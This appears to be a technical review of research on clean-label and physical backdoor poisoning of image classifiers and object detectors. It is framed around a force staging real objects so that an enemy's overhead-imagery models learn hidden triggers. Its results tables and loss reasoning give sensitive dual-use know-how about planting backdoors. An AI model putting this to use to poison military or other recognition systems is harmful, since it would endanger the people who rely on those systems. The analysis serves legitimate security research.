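The patches made for single pictures set an upper limit on effectiveness, because the program already had the picture in which it would place them. A digital poisoner also has the picture in advance, but a force that paints a roof before the enemy photographs it needs a pattern that works across whatever pictures the enemy may take. In this test, that requirement weakened the patches more than the limits on colour and detail did.

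Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers photograph a computed poison from above, label the photographs correctly and train a model on them. Chen and colleagues describe poisoning against physical objects as an open problem. The title of *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) suggests such a test, but only the trigger is a physical object. The poison consists of invisible changes to the pixels of the training pictures, so it is never photographed.

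## Real objects as triggers in correctly labelled images

A camera that blurs away a faint pattern will still record an object as large as a shipping container. Suppose a force keeps a red container beside each of its sheds. The enemy photographs the sheds, and its analysts correctly label them "shed". A model trained on these images may learn to treat a red container as evidence for that label. If the force later puts a red container beside a truck, the model might classify the truck as a shed. The container is then a backdoor trigger, although nobody has edited an image or applied a false label.

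Using real objects as triggers in correctly labelled images is the closest that backdoor research comes to staging. Researchers have tried versions of this attack with sunglasses, false beards and patches on satellite images, mostly as a baseline for more elaborate methods. It has usually failed, mainly because a model learns little from an image it already classifies correctly.

### Why a correct label teaches so little about the trigger

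Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the picture's label. Take a model that only has to tell sheds from trucks. With features xₖ and weights wₖ, it computes a score s = Σ wₖxₖ and turns this into a probability of "shed", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One training step of size η on a picture labelled "shed" changes each weight by

Δwₖ = η(1 − p)xₖ

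If one feature is 1 when a container is in view and 0 otherwise, each picture of a shed with a container adds η(1 − p) to that feature's weight, where 1 − p is the model's remaining error on the picture. The increase is 0.5η at p = 0.5 and 0.01η at p = 0.99, which is fifty times smaller. The same rule applies to the labelled class's weights in the last layer of a classifier with many classes.

| Picture (invented numbers) | p for its label | 1 − p | Push on the container's weight, compared with the last row |
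|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with a container, wrongly labelled "shed" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 times |
| Shed the model is unsure about | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 times |
| Shed the model mostly recognises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Shed the model recognises easily | 0.99 | 0.01 | Same |

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the label matters by pasting a small patch onto 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The attack succeeded 88 percent of the time when those pictures were mislabelled and 2.6 percent when they were labelled correctly. With correct labels and arbitrarily chosen triggers, attacks exceeded a 90 percent success rate only when about 70 percent of the target class carried the trigger. At that level, the model's accuracy on normal pictures of that class fell from 94 to around 85 percent, which a defender could notice.

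The remaining error never quite reaches zero, so the container's weight keeps growing during long training, but the weights of other features grow more. In another invented example, half the training pictures show sheds and half show trucks, and a tenth of the sheds have a container. A "building" feature is 1 for sheds and −1 for trucks. All weights start at zero, and a negative score means "truck".

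| Amount of training | Building weight | Container weight | Score of a truck beside a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 | 0.22 | −4.8 |
| About 150 units | 10 | 0.41 | −9.6 |

After 150 times as much training, the container weight has almost doubled, but the model classifies the truck as a truck with even higher confidence. If training continued indefinitely, the container weight would keep growing, but its ratio to the building weight would approach zero.

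A deep network also learns its features, so it can behave differently. Early in training it recognises sheds poorly, so 1 − p is large, and a bright container may be easier to learn than the shed. A pretrained backbone shortens this early phase because it already computes features that separate most objects.

### Making the true object harder to recognise

If a model learns nothing about the trigger from pictures it recognises easily, an attacker can try to make the pictures harder to recognise. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) built their attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* on this idea. Their trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. With wrong labels, about 75 poisoned pictures, or 0.15 percent of the training set, were enough for a very effective backdoor. Adding the pattern to correctly labelled pictures worked poorly even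 with 1,250 of them, a quarter of a class, and the success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes.

The team then tried two ways of altering the pictures before adding the pattern. One used a generative network to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, changed the pixels to raise the loss of a separately trained model. It moved each colour value by about 5 steps out of 255 on average, and every altered picture the team inspected still matched its label. With 75 of these pictures, 1.5 percent of the class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half the classes.

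The team also tracked the loss on 300 altered pictures of cars through a full training run. With the pattern in place, the loss was as low as on clean pictures, or lower. When they removed the pattern, the loss on the same cars was high and stayed high to the end of training. The network had learned to call these pictures cars because of the pattern, and long training did not teach it to recognise the cars themselves.

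What makes a picture hard to classify also matters. Tsipras and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the pictures strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. They suggest that the network learns only a weak link to the trigger from a picture without clear features, which is enough to classify a blurry picture but not to outweigh the features of a clear one later. Pixel changes that make a bird resemble another class are more useful to the attacker, because the network has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh the resemblance.

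The shed example leads to the same conclusion. If trained indefinitely, a model this simple approaches the weights that separate the classes by the widest gap. The table fixes the building weight at 1 and varies how strongly the sheds with containers look like sheds to the model.

| Building feature of the sheds with containers | Container weight | Score of a truck beside a container | Model's answer |
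|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary sheds) | 0 | −1 | Truck |
| 0.1 (barely recognisable) | 0.9 | −0.1 | Truck |
| −0.3 (look more like trucks) | 1.3 | 0.3 | Shed |

In this model, the sheds in the training pictures must look more like trucks than sheds to the classifier, while an analyst still calls them sheds. Hiding the shed is not quite enough. Feature collision has much the same requirement, which Tsipras and colleagues met by editing pixels.

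A force could use netting, shadow or dirt to make its sheds harder to recognise, but these would probably act more like random noise than like a computed change. They could also keep the sheds from getting the label the attacker wants, because annotators such as xView's skip mostly hidden objects and give unclear ones only a general label. No published test has used physical concealment in this way.

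Tsipras and colleagues also found that the pattern in one corner became almost useless when the training program randomly shifted and flipped the pictures. Repeating the pattern in all four corners fixed this weakness, and the attack then worked better than it had without shifting and flipping. The weakness matters for real objects because a force cannot control where its container appears in the enemy's training pictures or which way it points.

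### Real accessories with false labels

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, showed how well ordinary objects work as triggers when the labels are false. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven accessories. They then labelled photographs of people wearing one accessory with the name of a single chosen person, and trained a face recogniser on a set in which these photographs made up 25 percent.

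| Accessory | Attack success rate on VGG16 |
|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% |
| Sunglasses | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% |
| White tape | 98% |
| Bandana | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% |

The team used real objects as triggers, without computing a pattern or editing the photographs, and showed that such objects can plant a backdoor in varied light and at varied angles. The attack also survived heavy blurring and compression of the test pictures, especially with the two largest accessories, sunglasses and the bandana. The team did not blur or compress the training pictures. In a small test on everyday objects with an emoji sticker as the trigger, the success rate passed 90 percent once a tenth of the training images contained the sticker.

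The earrings worked poorly because of their position. Digitally moving them onto the face raised the attack's success rate from 69 to 99 percent, while moving sunglasses off the face lowered theirs to 81 percent and moving a bandana off lowered its rate to 72. The network relied mostly on the middle of the face. A container beside a truck is positioned more like the earrings, so it might also work poorly, although a model trained on whole scenes may rely more on surroundings than a face recogniser does.

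An honest labeller would undo this attack by writing the correct names. An attacker who stages the scene therefore needs the version in which the person wearing the sunglasses is labelled with their own name.

### The same sunglasses with true labels

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, ran that test. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten other volunteers, again with seven accessories. In each trial they chose two people and added photographs of the second person in sunglasses, labelled with that person's own name, to the training set. They then tested whether the model identified the first person as the second when the first wore sunglasses.

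The team retrained all of a ResNet-50 already trained on millions of faces. They compared the attack using unedited photographs with one that added faint pixel noise, computed by gradient matching, to photographs of the second person without sunglasses. The noise had a perturbation budget of 16/255. The poison rates below are shares of the second person's photographs, and each figure is averaged over ten runs.

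| Pair | Unedited sunglasses, 5% | Unedited sunglasses, 10% | Pixel noise, 5% | Pixel noise, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 taken for 7 | 35% | 81.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 2 taken for 0 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 99.4% |
| 4 taken for 3 | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 6 taken for 8 | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| 9 taken for 5 | 0% | 0% | 95.6% | 97.8% |

For four of the five pairs, real sunglasses in correctly labelled photographs had no effect, as the 1 − p argument predicts. The network exceeded 99 percent accuracy within the first 10 of 40 training passes, so for most of its training it had almost no error left to correct on a familiar face in sunglasses.

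The pixel noise succeeded 85 to 100 percent of the time, but no arrangement of real objects could reproduce it. When Dao and colleagues magnified the noise, they could see the shape of the sunglasses and features of the first person. At 8/255, the noise's success rate on the four ordinary pairs fell to between 0 and 51 percent.

### Why the fifth pair was different

Before the attack, when the training set had no sunglasses photographs, the model already mistook person 1 for person 7 in 26 percent of the test photographs. Dao and colleagues attribute this to an existing bias in the data. They think person 7's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses, so the model had already learned to associate dark frames with that person.

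They tested this separately on a person who wore black glasses in most photographs. The error rate without added photographs was again 26.21 percent, so this may be the same pair under different numbers. Adding 12 photographs in sunglasses, 5 percent of the class, raised the rate to 75 percent. That is more than double the 35 percent in the main test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The team next added 23 photographs of the target person in sunglasses, and the attack's success rate was 62 percent. They then removed the 34 photographs of the target person whose features were closest to those of the other person in sunglasses, and success fell to 6 percent. Removing 34 random photographs instead left it at 70 percent. At least 11 of the 34 closest photographs must have been ordinary ones, since the team had added only 23. The 6 percent rate was also well below the 26 percent measured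 before the team added any photographs in sunglasses. Both facts support the explanation that the person's ordinary photographs had already made the attack easier.

The sunglasses also helped the attack by hiding part of the face, which left fewer of the person's real features for the trigger to override. Dao and colleagues found that the model recognised one volunteer mainly by the area around the eyes and another mainly by the right cheek. Sunglasses made the first volunteer much harder to identify.

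The four results of zero are less general than they look. The same paper repeats the test at a poison rate of 10 percent, with two other network types and a partly different set of pairs.

| Pair | VGG16, unedited sunglasses | Inception-ResNet, unedited sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 taken for 7 | 64% | 5% |
| 3 taken for 6 | 99% | 61% |
| 5 taken for 1 | 42% | 4% |
| 6 taken for 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 taken for 3 | 4% | 0.3% |
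| 9 taken for 5 | 0% | 0% |

On VGG16, three of the six pairs were seriously vulnerable to unedited photographs. The strongest result, 99 percent, involved the volunteer whom the model recognised by the eyes. An attack with real objects and true labels can therefore work very well when the data and the network suit it. On this evidence, an attacker could not predict success without knowing both, since the pair that reached 81.5 percent on ResNet-50 reached only 5 percent on Inception-ResNet.

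The final version of the paper, published in 2026 as *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, drops the table of five pairs. It adds 90 public figures to the ten volunteers and tests one randomly chosen pair for each accessory. It also uses real photographs of a cat with a tennis ball or a phone to test whether the model mistakes the cat for a koala or a red panda. The unedited attack pastes a picture of the object onto correctly labelled images of koalas and red pandas, because the team had no photographs of those animals with real tennis balls and phones. For all the results below, the team retrained the networks in full.

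| Trigger | Unedited or pasted, true labels | Attack by Tsipras and colleagues | Pixel noise, true labels | Real photographs, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| False beard | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 0.1% | 0.9% | 75.3% | 73% |
| Phone | 0% | 0% | 61.5% | 56.4% |

When the team froze the backbone and trained only the last layer, the unedited attack still scored zero, and the attack by Tsipras and colleagues reached at most 12.6 percent. The earlier exceptions still stand, because these new zeros come from only one pair per accessory. But the zeros show that the attack can also fail with accessories other than sunglasses and with a model that has more than ten people to choose from.

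The last column matters for overhead images. The tennis ball and the phone could appear anywhere in the picture and at any size, and they were weaker triggers than the accessories even with false labels. Objects parked around a depot are more like a tennis ball near a cat than sunglasses on a cropped and centred face. The attacker also had to know the network for the pixel noise to work. With the tennis ball, noise built on one common network fooled that network in 81.5 percent of trials, but fooled three other types of network in at most 0.4 percent.

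An attacker who stages scenes may do best by exploiting bias already in the enemy's data, because a force creates some of it without trying. If its launchers usually stand beside the same kind of support vehicle, an enemy model may already have learned to associate that vehicle with launchers. Staged scenes would then strengthen an existing flaw rather than create one. A defender can look for the same flaw. According to the final paper, Wenger and other researchers proposed an algorithm in 2022 that searches existing image collections for objects that could serve as triggers.

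### A computed patch shown to a camera

Zeng and colleagues tried to make a visible trigger work with true labels by choosing a better trigger. An arbitrary object has no connection with the class, so the model has to learn the link from scratch. Their program computes the pattern that most raises a surrogate model's confidence that pictures of a chosen class belong to that class. It needs examples of that class and some public pictures of the same general kind, such as other people's faces for a face recogniser, but none of the defender's other data. A force being photographed would have plenty of pictures of its own equipment to use as the class examples.

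Their main experiments used a faint pattern across the whole picture that changed each pixel by at most 16/255. With 25 poisoned bird images in CIFAR-10, 0.5 percent of the class, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time when the team tripled the pattern's strength on the test pictures. The attack also worked on other networks, with success rates of 82 to 100 percent across nine combinations of surrogate and defender's model. But a force that can only stage the scene cannot add a faint pattern to the whole photograph.

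For a physical version, the team shrank the pattern to a visible square of 8 by 8 pixels in a 64-by-64 picture. The program designed the square to work despite changes in position, rotation and colour. The team pasted it onto 50 pictures of bullfrogs, a tenth of that class and 0.05 percent of the training set, and left the labels and the rest of each picture unchanged. When they displayed the square on a phone screen in front of a camera, the poisoned model switched its answer to "bullfrog". Models poisoned in the same way with a white square or a square of random noise did not.

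This is the most encouraging result for an attacker who can add only visible objects to a scene, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports no success rate for the physical test and offers only a video and screenshots. Dao and colleagues point out that the paper lacks the details needed to judge the attack. The square in the poisoned training pictures was also pasted in rather than photographed as part of the scene.

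The physical tests also did not include an unpoisoned model shown the same computed square. A pattern designed to look like a bullfrog to one model might fool another that was never trained on it, as an ordinary adversarial patch does. In the digital tests, unpoisoned models made the intended error less than 1 percent of the time, so poisoning clearly mattered there. Without the same comparison in the physical tests, it is unclear how much of the effect came from poisoning.

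A square that covers an eighth of the picture's width would also be large on the ground. In a satellite image of an area 200 metres wide, it would measure 25 metres across.

### Patches on satellite images of Shanghai

Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, moved the experiment to satellite images. They trained a classifier to detect whether a picture of part of Shanghai contained a building, using 3,650 training pictures and 927 test pictures. To simulate an attacker who wanted to hide buildings, they added patches only to training pictures without buildings, which kept every label true. They then put the patches on the roofs of buildings in the test pictures.

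The researchers added the patches digitally but tried to imitate something a person could build. They used software to locate buildings so that each test patch fit entirely on one roof and covered only a limited part of it, and they put no patches in images with open water. They made one kind of patch with a standard evasion attack and the other with a generative network. Either kind could in principle have fooled a classifier without any poisoning.

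The table shows the classifier's accuracy on patched buildings as a share of its accuracy without an attack (about 93 percent). A successful backdoor would have pushed these figures towards zero.

| Share of training pictures with a patch | Patch from an evasion attack | Patch from a generative network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101% | 89% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 15% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 96% |

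Seven of the eight results lie between 96 and 101 percent, so the backdoor essentially failed, even though more than a thousand training pictures carried a patch at the highest poison rate. The exception was 89 percent at the lowest rate, with only about 37 patched pictures. If the model had learned the patch from those 37, it should have learned it better from ten times as many, yet accuracy was then back at 99 percent. The drop looks more like variation between training runs or individual patches than learning, but the paper reports no repeated runs that could confirm this.

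Lanier and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure. The first is that a backdoor needs an extremely accurate model, and theirs was only good. Other results contradict this. The digital attack by Zeng and colleagues succeeded 86 percent of the time on a model with only 65 percent ordinary accuracy, while the unedited sunglasses failed on face recognisers that were more than 99 percent accurate. Under the 1 − p rule, a less accurate model should be easier to backdoor, because it has more error left for the trigger to reduce.

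They also suggest that the patch has to stay the same. They noticed that small variations between training pictures could erase what the model had learned about the patch, though they give no figures. The corner pattern's failure when the pictures shifted supports this, as do the weaker results for tennis balls and phones. But variation cannot be the whole explanation, because Wenger and colleagues photographed their accessories in many conditions and still got 98 percent or more from six of the seven, using false labels. Variation probably weakens a trigger, and a true label then does too little to compensate.

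The third suggestion is that the patch was a confounder. The team argues that because the patch appeared only in pictures without buildings, it matched the absence of buildings so closely that the model relied on the building features instead. But a close link with the label is normally what makes a trigger work, and the false-label attacks have it too. The explanation makes more sense as a version of the 1 − p argument, in which the model could already classify the pictures without buildings, so training did little to teach it the patch.

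Even that may not be enough here. In the training run shown in the paper, the average loss levelled off at about 0.25, and the classifier was wrong on about 9 percent of pictures. Its average remaining error was therefore at least 0.045, several times the 0.01 of a model that gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent. Either the patched pictures were much easier to classify than average, as open fields might be, or something else was limiting the attack.

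Training lasted only about ten passes over the data, which could have been too few for a weak effect to build up. The test patches also left most of each building in view, which could have given the model enough evidence for the right answer. Sunglasses, by contrast, cover some of the features that a face recogniser uses most.

The team could have distinguished between these explanations by putting the same patch on pictures that were hard for the clean model, or by training for longer. Nobody appears to have published either test on overhead images, or to have repeated the experiment with real objects photographed from above.

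## Poisoning object detectors whose boxes and classes are correct

The classifier tested on satellite images of Shanghai gave one answer per picture. A force that wants to hide trucks is more likely to face an object detector, which boxes and names each vehicle. Annotators label its training images by boxing every object on a list of classes and leaving the rest unmarked. The unmarked areas also work as labels, because the training program treats them as containing none of the listed objects. An attacker who puts things in those areas can influence the model without any annotator making a mistake.

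### How a detector trains

A detector first proposes many candidate boxes. YOLO detectors, for example, divide the picture into a grid and propose several boxes for each cell. A 40-by-40 grid with three boxes per cell gives 4,800 candidates.

The training program compares each candidate box with the annotators' boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A candidate typically needs about 0.5 to count as a match. If a picture shows ten trucks and each matches one candidate, the other 4,790 candidates count as background.

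Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, write the training loss as

L = α₁L_cls + α₂L_box + α₃L_obj

where L_cls measures errors in class, L_box errors in position and L_obj errors in the model's confidence that a box contains an object. The α values set the weight of each part. Class and position matter only for matched candidates, but every candidate has a confidence score. In the classic YOLO formula, an unmatched candidate with confidence C adds λC² to the loss, where λ is another weight, so training pushes C towards zero. For a matched candidate, training pushes C towards its IoU with the annotated box.

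Other designs also learn from the blank areas. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first filters out areas it classifies as background, and the second assigns classes to the rest. DETR makes a fixed number of predictions per picture, matches each annotated object to the prediction that fits it best, and trains the remaining predictions to output "no object".

### What a blank area teaches

A clean-label attacker who wants a classifier to mistake trucks for sheds needs photographs of sheds that train the model to make that mistake. Against a detector, the attacker can instead try to make the truck count as background. Any object that is not on the class list and stands on open ground is a correctly annotated example of background, and one scene can contain dozens of these objects.

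A region correctly left without a box has much the same weakness as a correct class label, because it adds little to what the model has already learned. For an unmatched candidate box with confidence C, the loss λC² has slope 2λC, so the push to lower its confidence weakens as that confidence falls. The numbers below are invented, with λ set to 1.

| What stands on the unboxed ground | Confidence C | Push (2C) |
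|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| An unfamiliar panel | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Something that looks much like a truck | 0.60 | 1.20 |

By this reasoning, a dummy truck would have a large effect if the analyst recognised it as a dummy and correctly left it unboxed. The detector would learn to be less confident about truck-like shapes. If the pixels showed a difference between dummies and real trucks, the detector could learn it and might improve. If they didn't, real trucks with correct boxes would raise its confidence again, and the result would depend on how many dummies and real trucks were in the training data. This is an inference from the loss formula, and no published experiment appears to test it.

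### *Attacking by Aligning*

*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) presents an attack that uses the blank areas of images. The attacker can alter some training images but not the annotation files, and knows nothing else about the training. The trigger is a small square of coarse random noise.

To make the detector miss objects, a program pastes five copies of the square into each chosen training image, at random positions that don't touch an annotated box or another copy. The annotations stay correct because the square belongs to none of the listed classes and covers no object. The detector learns to associate the square with background. After training, if the attacker pastes the square onto the centre of an object of any class, the detector may no longer report that object.

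To make the detector find objects that aren't there, the program pastes the square onto the centre of every training object of one class, such as hair dryers. The square doesn't change an object's class or position, so the labels remain correct. When the attacker later pastes the square onto empty background, the detector draws a box there and labels it a hair dryer.

The team used COCO, a standard collection with 118,000 training photographs of everyday scenes. The table shows how the disappearance attack did on YOLOv3.

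| Share of training images with squares | Number of images | Objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,180 | 43.9% |
| 5% | 5,900 | 92.6% |
| 10% | 11,800 | 93.5% |
| 20% | 23,600 | 91.9% |
| 50% | 59,000 | 93.1% |
| 100% | 118,000 | 99.5% |

When the team pasted the square onto objects in front of an unpoisoned YOLOv3, only 6.6 percent disappeared from its detections, so poisoning caused most of the effect. At the 10 percent poisoning rate, ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Other detectors were harder to attack. The attack reached 86 percent on the newer YOLOv8 at the same rate. It reached only 77 percent on Faster R-CNN and 51 percent on DETR, even with squares in every training image.

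The false-object attack succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time on all four detectors, with squares in about 190 training images, or 0.16 percent of the total. That percentage is misleadingly small, because those images included every hair dryer in the training set. Arbitrary triggers with correct labels also had to cover most of a class to work well on classifiers. Cheng and colleagues did not report results for marking only part of a class.

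Both backdoors also survived fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images. More than 90 percent of marked objects still disappeared, and the false-object attack still worked nearly every time.

It is not obvious why the disappearance attack works so well, since a noise square on open ground should give the model little to correct. Cheng and colleagues found that the attack was already highly effective after one pass through the training data, when the model presumably still had a lot to learn about backgrounds. They suspect that the model easily learns to treat the square as background because background consists largely of simple textures. The square's position may also matter, because it sat at the centre of each test object, and in YOLO the cell containing an object's centre is responsible for reporting that object.

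The size of the square matters. Cheng and colleagues used squares of a fixed size in training and testing. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, repeated the attack with test triggers scaled to a tenth of each object's shorter side. Only 32 to 38 percent of objects disappeared, depending on the detector. Varying the trigger's size during training raised this to 55 to 80 percent, but where it reached 80 percent, the detector's mean average precision fell from 50 to 38 percent, a drop that a defender would probably notice.

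### Could a force stage the placements?

It is much easier to imagine these placements in a physical scene than the computed noise of earlier attacks. A panel on open ground does not have to line up with a pixel grid, and the same design works for every picture. The pattern is coarse because the team made it by enlarging a four-by-four block of random noise. It still worked when they blended it into the pictures at half strength, but they tested this only with squares in every training image.

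Overhead cameras might even help the attacker. An object's size in pixels changes with distance in street photographs, but a panel always covers about the same number of pixels in satellite images with a fixed ground sample distance. The size mismatch that weakened the attack in the retest could therefore be smaller. The attack doesn't in principle require pasting, but the team pasted every square, and nobody seems to have trained a detector on photographs of real panels.

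The main difficulty is the size of the target. Cheng and colleagues tested only objects at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger. Their smallest trigger was 10 pixels wide, which is 3 metres on the ground at 30 centimetres per pixel, so the object would have to measure at least 15 metres each way. A truck in such an image is only about 8 pixels wide, so its trigger would have to be less than 2 pixels wide. The retest also excluded trucks, because it used triggers of at least 4 pixels and therefore objects at least 40 pixels, or 12 metres, across. The results apply more to large buildings and ships than to vehicles seen from space. In images from a low-flying drone with 5.6-centimetre pixels, the same truck would measure about 125 by 45 pixels, which is large enough for the retest's rule.

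The attack also needs many poisoned images. In a training set of 150,000 images, about the size of Maven's first ones, poisoning 5 percent would take 7,500 images and poisoning 1 percent would take 1,500. Cheng and colleagues did not test disappearance attacks at rates below 1 percent. Photographs of panels in an empty field would probably never reach training, so the panels would have to stand near something that annotators wanted to box.

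The attacker would also need to know which objects annotators box. A shipping container would be a poor trigger for a detector trained on xView, because xView has a class for them. Annotators would box the container, and the detector would learn to find it instead of ignoring it.

To make a detector report false objects, a force could put a panel on every vehicle it owns of a rare type. It could not mark vehicles in older photographs or those that belong to other armies, so the enemy's training examples of that type would include unmarked vehicles. A panel on bare ground might later produce a false detection, but if an analyst looked at the picture and saw only the panel, the attack would at best waste the analyst's time.

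### Pictures that change after annotation

Real photographs can poison a detector effectively when their annotations are false. For *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), Ma, Li and colleagues bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear for about $3.50 and filmed volunteers wearing it. They drew boxes around everyone in the training images except the person in the shirt. In most of the 19 test videos, which varied in distance, angle and lighting, the poisoned detectors missed the wearer in all or nearly all frames. The attack worked on Faster R-CNN only after the team also changed how that model was trained.

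In these tests the camera recorded the trigger in both the training images and the test videos, as a scene-staging attacker would need. But a person in the scene had no box, and an honest annotator would have drawn one.

*TransCAB* (2022), a follow-up by largely the same team, looks for a way past honest annotators. They usually work on the full-size image, while training software shrinks it to a standard size such as 416 by 416 pixels. The attacker exploits the difference by starting with a large photograph S, which doesn't show the person in the T-shirt, and a small picture T, which does. A program then searches for the smallest change Δ to the large photograph such that

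|scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε

at every pixel, where "scale" is the shrinking step and ε is the allowed error. The annotator sees a bicycle and a person, say, and correctly boxes both. After shrinking, the training picture also contains the person in the T-shirt, without a box. The other objects must stay in the same places, so the team made S by enlarging the scene and erasing the wearer with an editing tool.

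With 20 poisoned images among 14,041, the T-shirt hid its wearer about 90 to 94 percent of the time, averaged over 16 real videos. Those 20 images were chosen to show the front of the shirt in a range of scenes. Randomly chosen sets of 20 had success rates from 59 to 94 percent. Images made for YOLOv4 also worked 86 percent of the time on YOLOv3, but only 36 percent on CenterNet, a different kind of detector.

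In *TransCAB*, the annotations look correct to the people who check them, but the shrunken image used for training shows an object that has no box. The attack therefore has the same effect as a false label. It also requires digital access, because the attacker must set individual pixel values in the file and know the size and method of shrinking, and someone who only stages the scene can do neither.

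Even without tampering, annotations could fail to match a training picture, though less severely. When annotators skip a mostly hidden object or overlook a visible one, the detector trains on it as background. One of *TransCAB*'s tests suggests that this can matter. *TransCAB* poisoned a detector with images whose boxes came from unrelated pictures, so most of the objects had no correct box. The T-shirt still hid its wearer about as well, but other people and bicycles in the scene often went undetected too. If annotators skip well-hidden vehicles, a detector might likewise learn to overlook similar vehicles that are easier to see, though this is untested and *TransCAB*'s boxes were badly wrong.

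*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also describes a clean-annotation attack. In a real-world test, the attack made a small driverless vehicle mistake a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. The trigger was a physical object, but the team generated the poisoned training examples digitally. Lane detectors also trace lines instead of matching boxes, so the background argument does not apply to them directly.

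### A trigger for laser scanners

*Mirage*, published in June 2026, describes an attacker very close to one who stages the scene. This attacker has no access to files, labels or training, and only leaves an object where data-collection vehicles will pass. The vehicles carry LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure distances and record the surroundings as a cloud of points. Honest annotators then draw boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

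The researchers added computed points to KITTI, a public driving dataset, and left its annotations unchanged. They did not build or scan an object, so the experiment did not test that scenario in the physical world.

A program arranged 250 points in a ball about 2 metres wide so that a surrogate detector would report a car there. The team copied the points to make 1,000 and added the ball to a car in 16 of 3,260 training frames. After training, they added the ball to pedestrians and cyclists. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a ball of random points.

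| What happened to pedestrians and cyclists with the ball | Computed ball | Random ball |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reported a car instead | 73% | 42% |
| Detector reported neither the person nor a car | 26% | 58% |
| Total no longer detected correctly | 99% | 100% |

The computed design of the ball helped make the detector mistake people for cars, but a ball of random points hid people just as well. On a second detector, with 10 percent of frames poisoned, the random ball produced more false cars than the computed one (56.5 against 47.5 percent). The computed ball did better only when the team counted just the more confident detections (25.5 against 8 percent). The paper reports no test of an unpoisoned detector on scenes containing the ball, so the contribution of the poisoning is unknown. A thousand extra points might overwhelm the few that a pedestrian returns, even if the detector had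 never trained on the ball.

The simulation also favors the attacker because it adds points without removing any, whereas a real object would block the laser from whatever was behind it. *Mirage* proposes a physical version made of chrome reflectors on thin black struts. The materials seem realistic, but *Mirage* leaves building and scanning the object to future work.

### What false labels add

BadDet, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, is the usual dirty-label standard for detectors, and TNO has since tested it on military vehicles. The attacker pastes a trigger into training images and edits the annotations to match. Deleting a box trains the detector to miss an object, adding a box trains it to report one that isn't there, and changing the class can make it misname the object marked with the trigger or every object in the picture.

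Even with false labels, BadDet works less well than its success rates suggest, because the detector often draws a second box with the correct class, and an analyst who sees both boxes can still find the object. When Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet on COCO, three detectors assigned the attacker's class to more than 99 percent of marked objects but also reported the correct class for 45 to 76 percent of them. The team also tested photographs of real traffic signs that carried physical triggers. Four detectors reported the wrong class for 80 to 94 percent of the signs but also reported the correct class for 22 to 99 percent.

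Dunnett and colleagues concluded that poisoned data alone does not reliably plant a backdoor in a detector. Their attack, BadDet+, requires the attacker to control training, because it adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model recognises a marked object.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, April 2026) assumes even more access, with an attacker who controls the labels and the training and supplies the finished model. The team photographed a real mug from several angles, pasted the photos into 30 or 70 percent of the training images, depending on the goal, and changed the annotations to match. Averaged over many positions in the image, the mug triggered the backdoor 91 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a trigger that was always in the same corner during training. The mug was also pasted into the test images, so these results do not show that a real mug in front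 of a camera would work.

Liu and colleagues' findings about variation are more useful for judging staged scenes. When they trained a detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide and then shrank the trigger to 10 pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 87 percent to less than 10 percent. Other teams had similar problems with real cameras. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that fixed patterns became much less reliable as angle and distance changed, and it used a real basketball instead. Qian and colleagues blame fixed trigger sizes for most of the poor results in the real world. An attacker's own photographs would supply some variation in angle and position without extra work. But all of this evidence comes from attacks that used false labels or controlled the training, so it is weak evidence on whether variation would help when the labels are true.

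*CIS-BA* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme from staging. Its attacker changes only the labels and leaves every image alone.

### From street photographs to overhead images

Nobody appears to have published a clean-label attack on a detector trained on DOTA, xView or VisDrone, three standard aerial image datasets. The closest work is *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests a backdoor on two other aerial datasets, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR. The attacker shifts the boxes or changes the classes, so the labels are false. The shifted boxes include more background, which Huang and colleagues say helps plant the backdoor on tiny objects.

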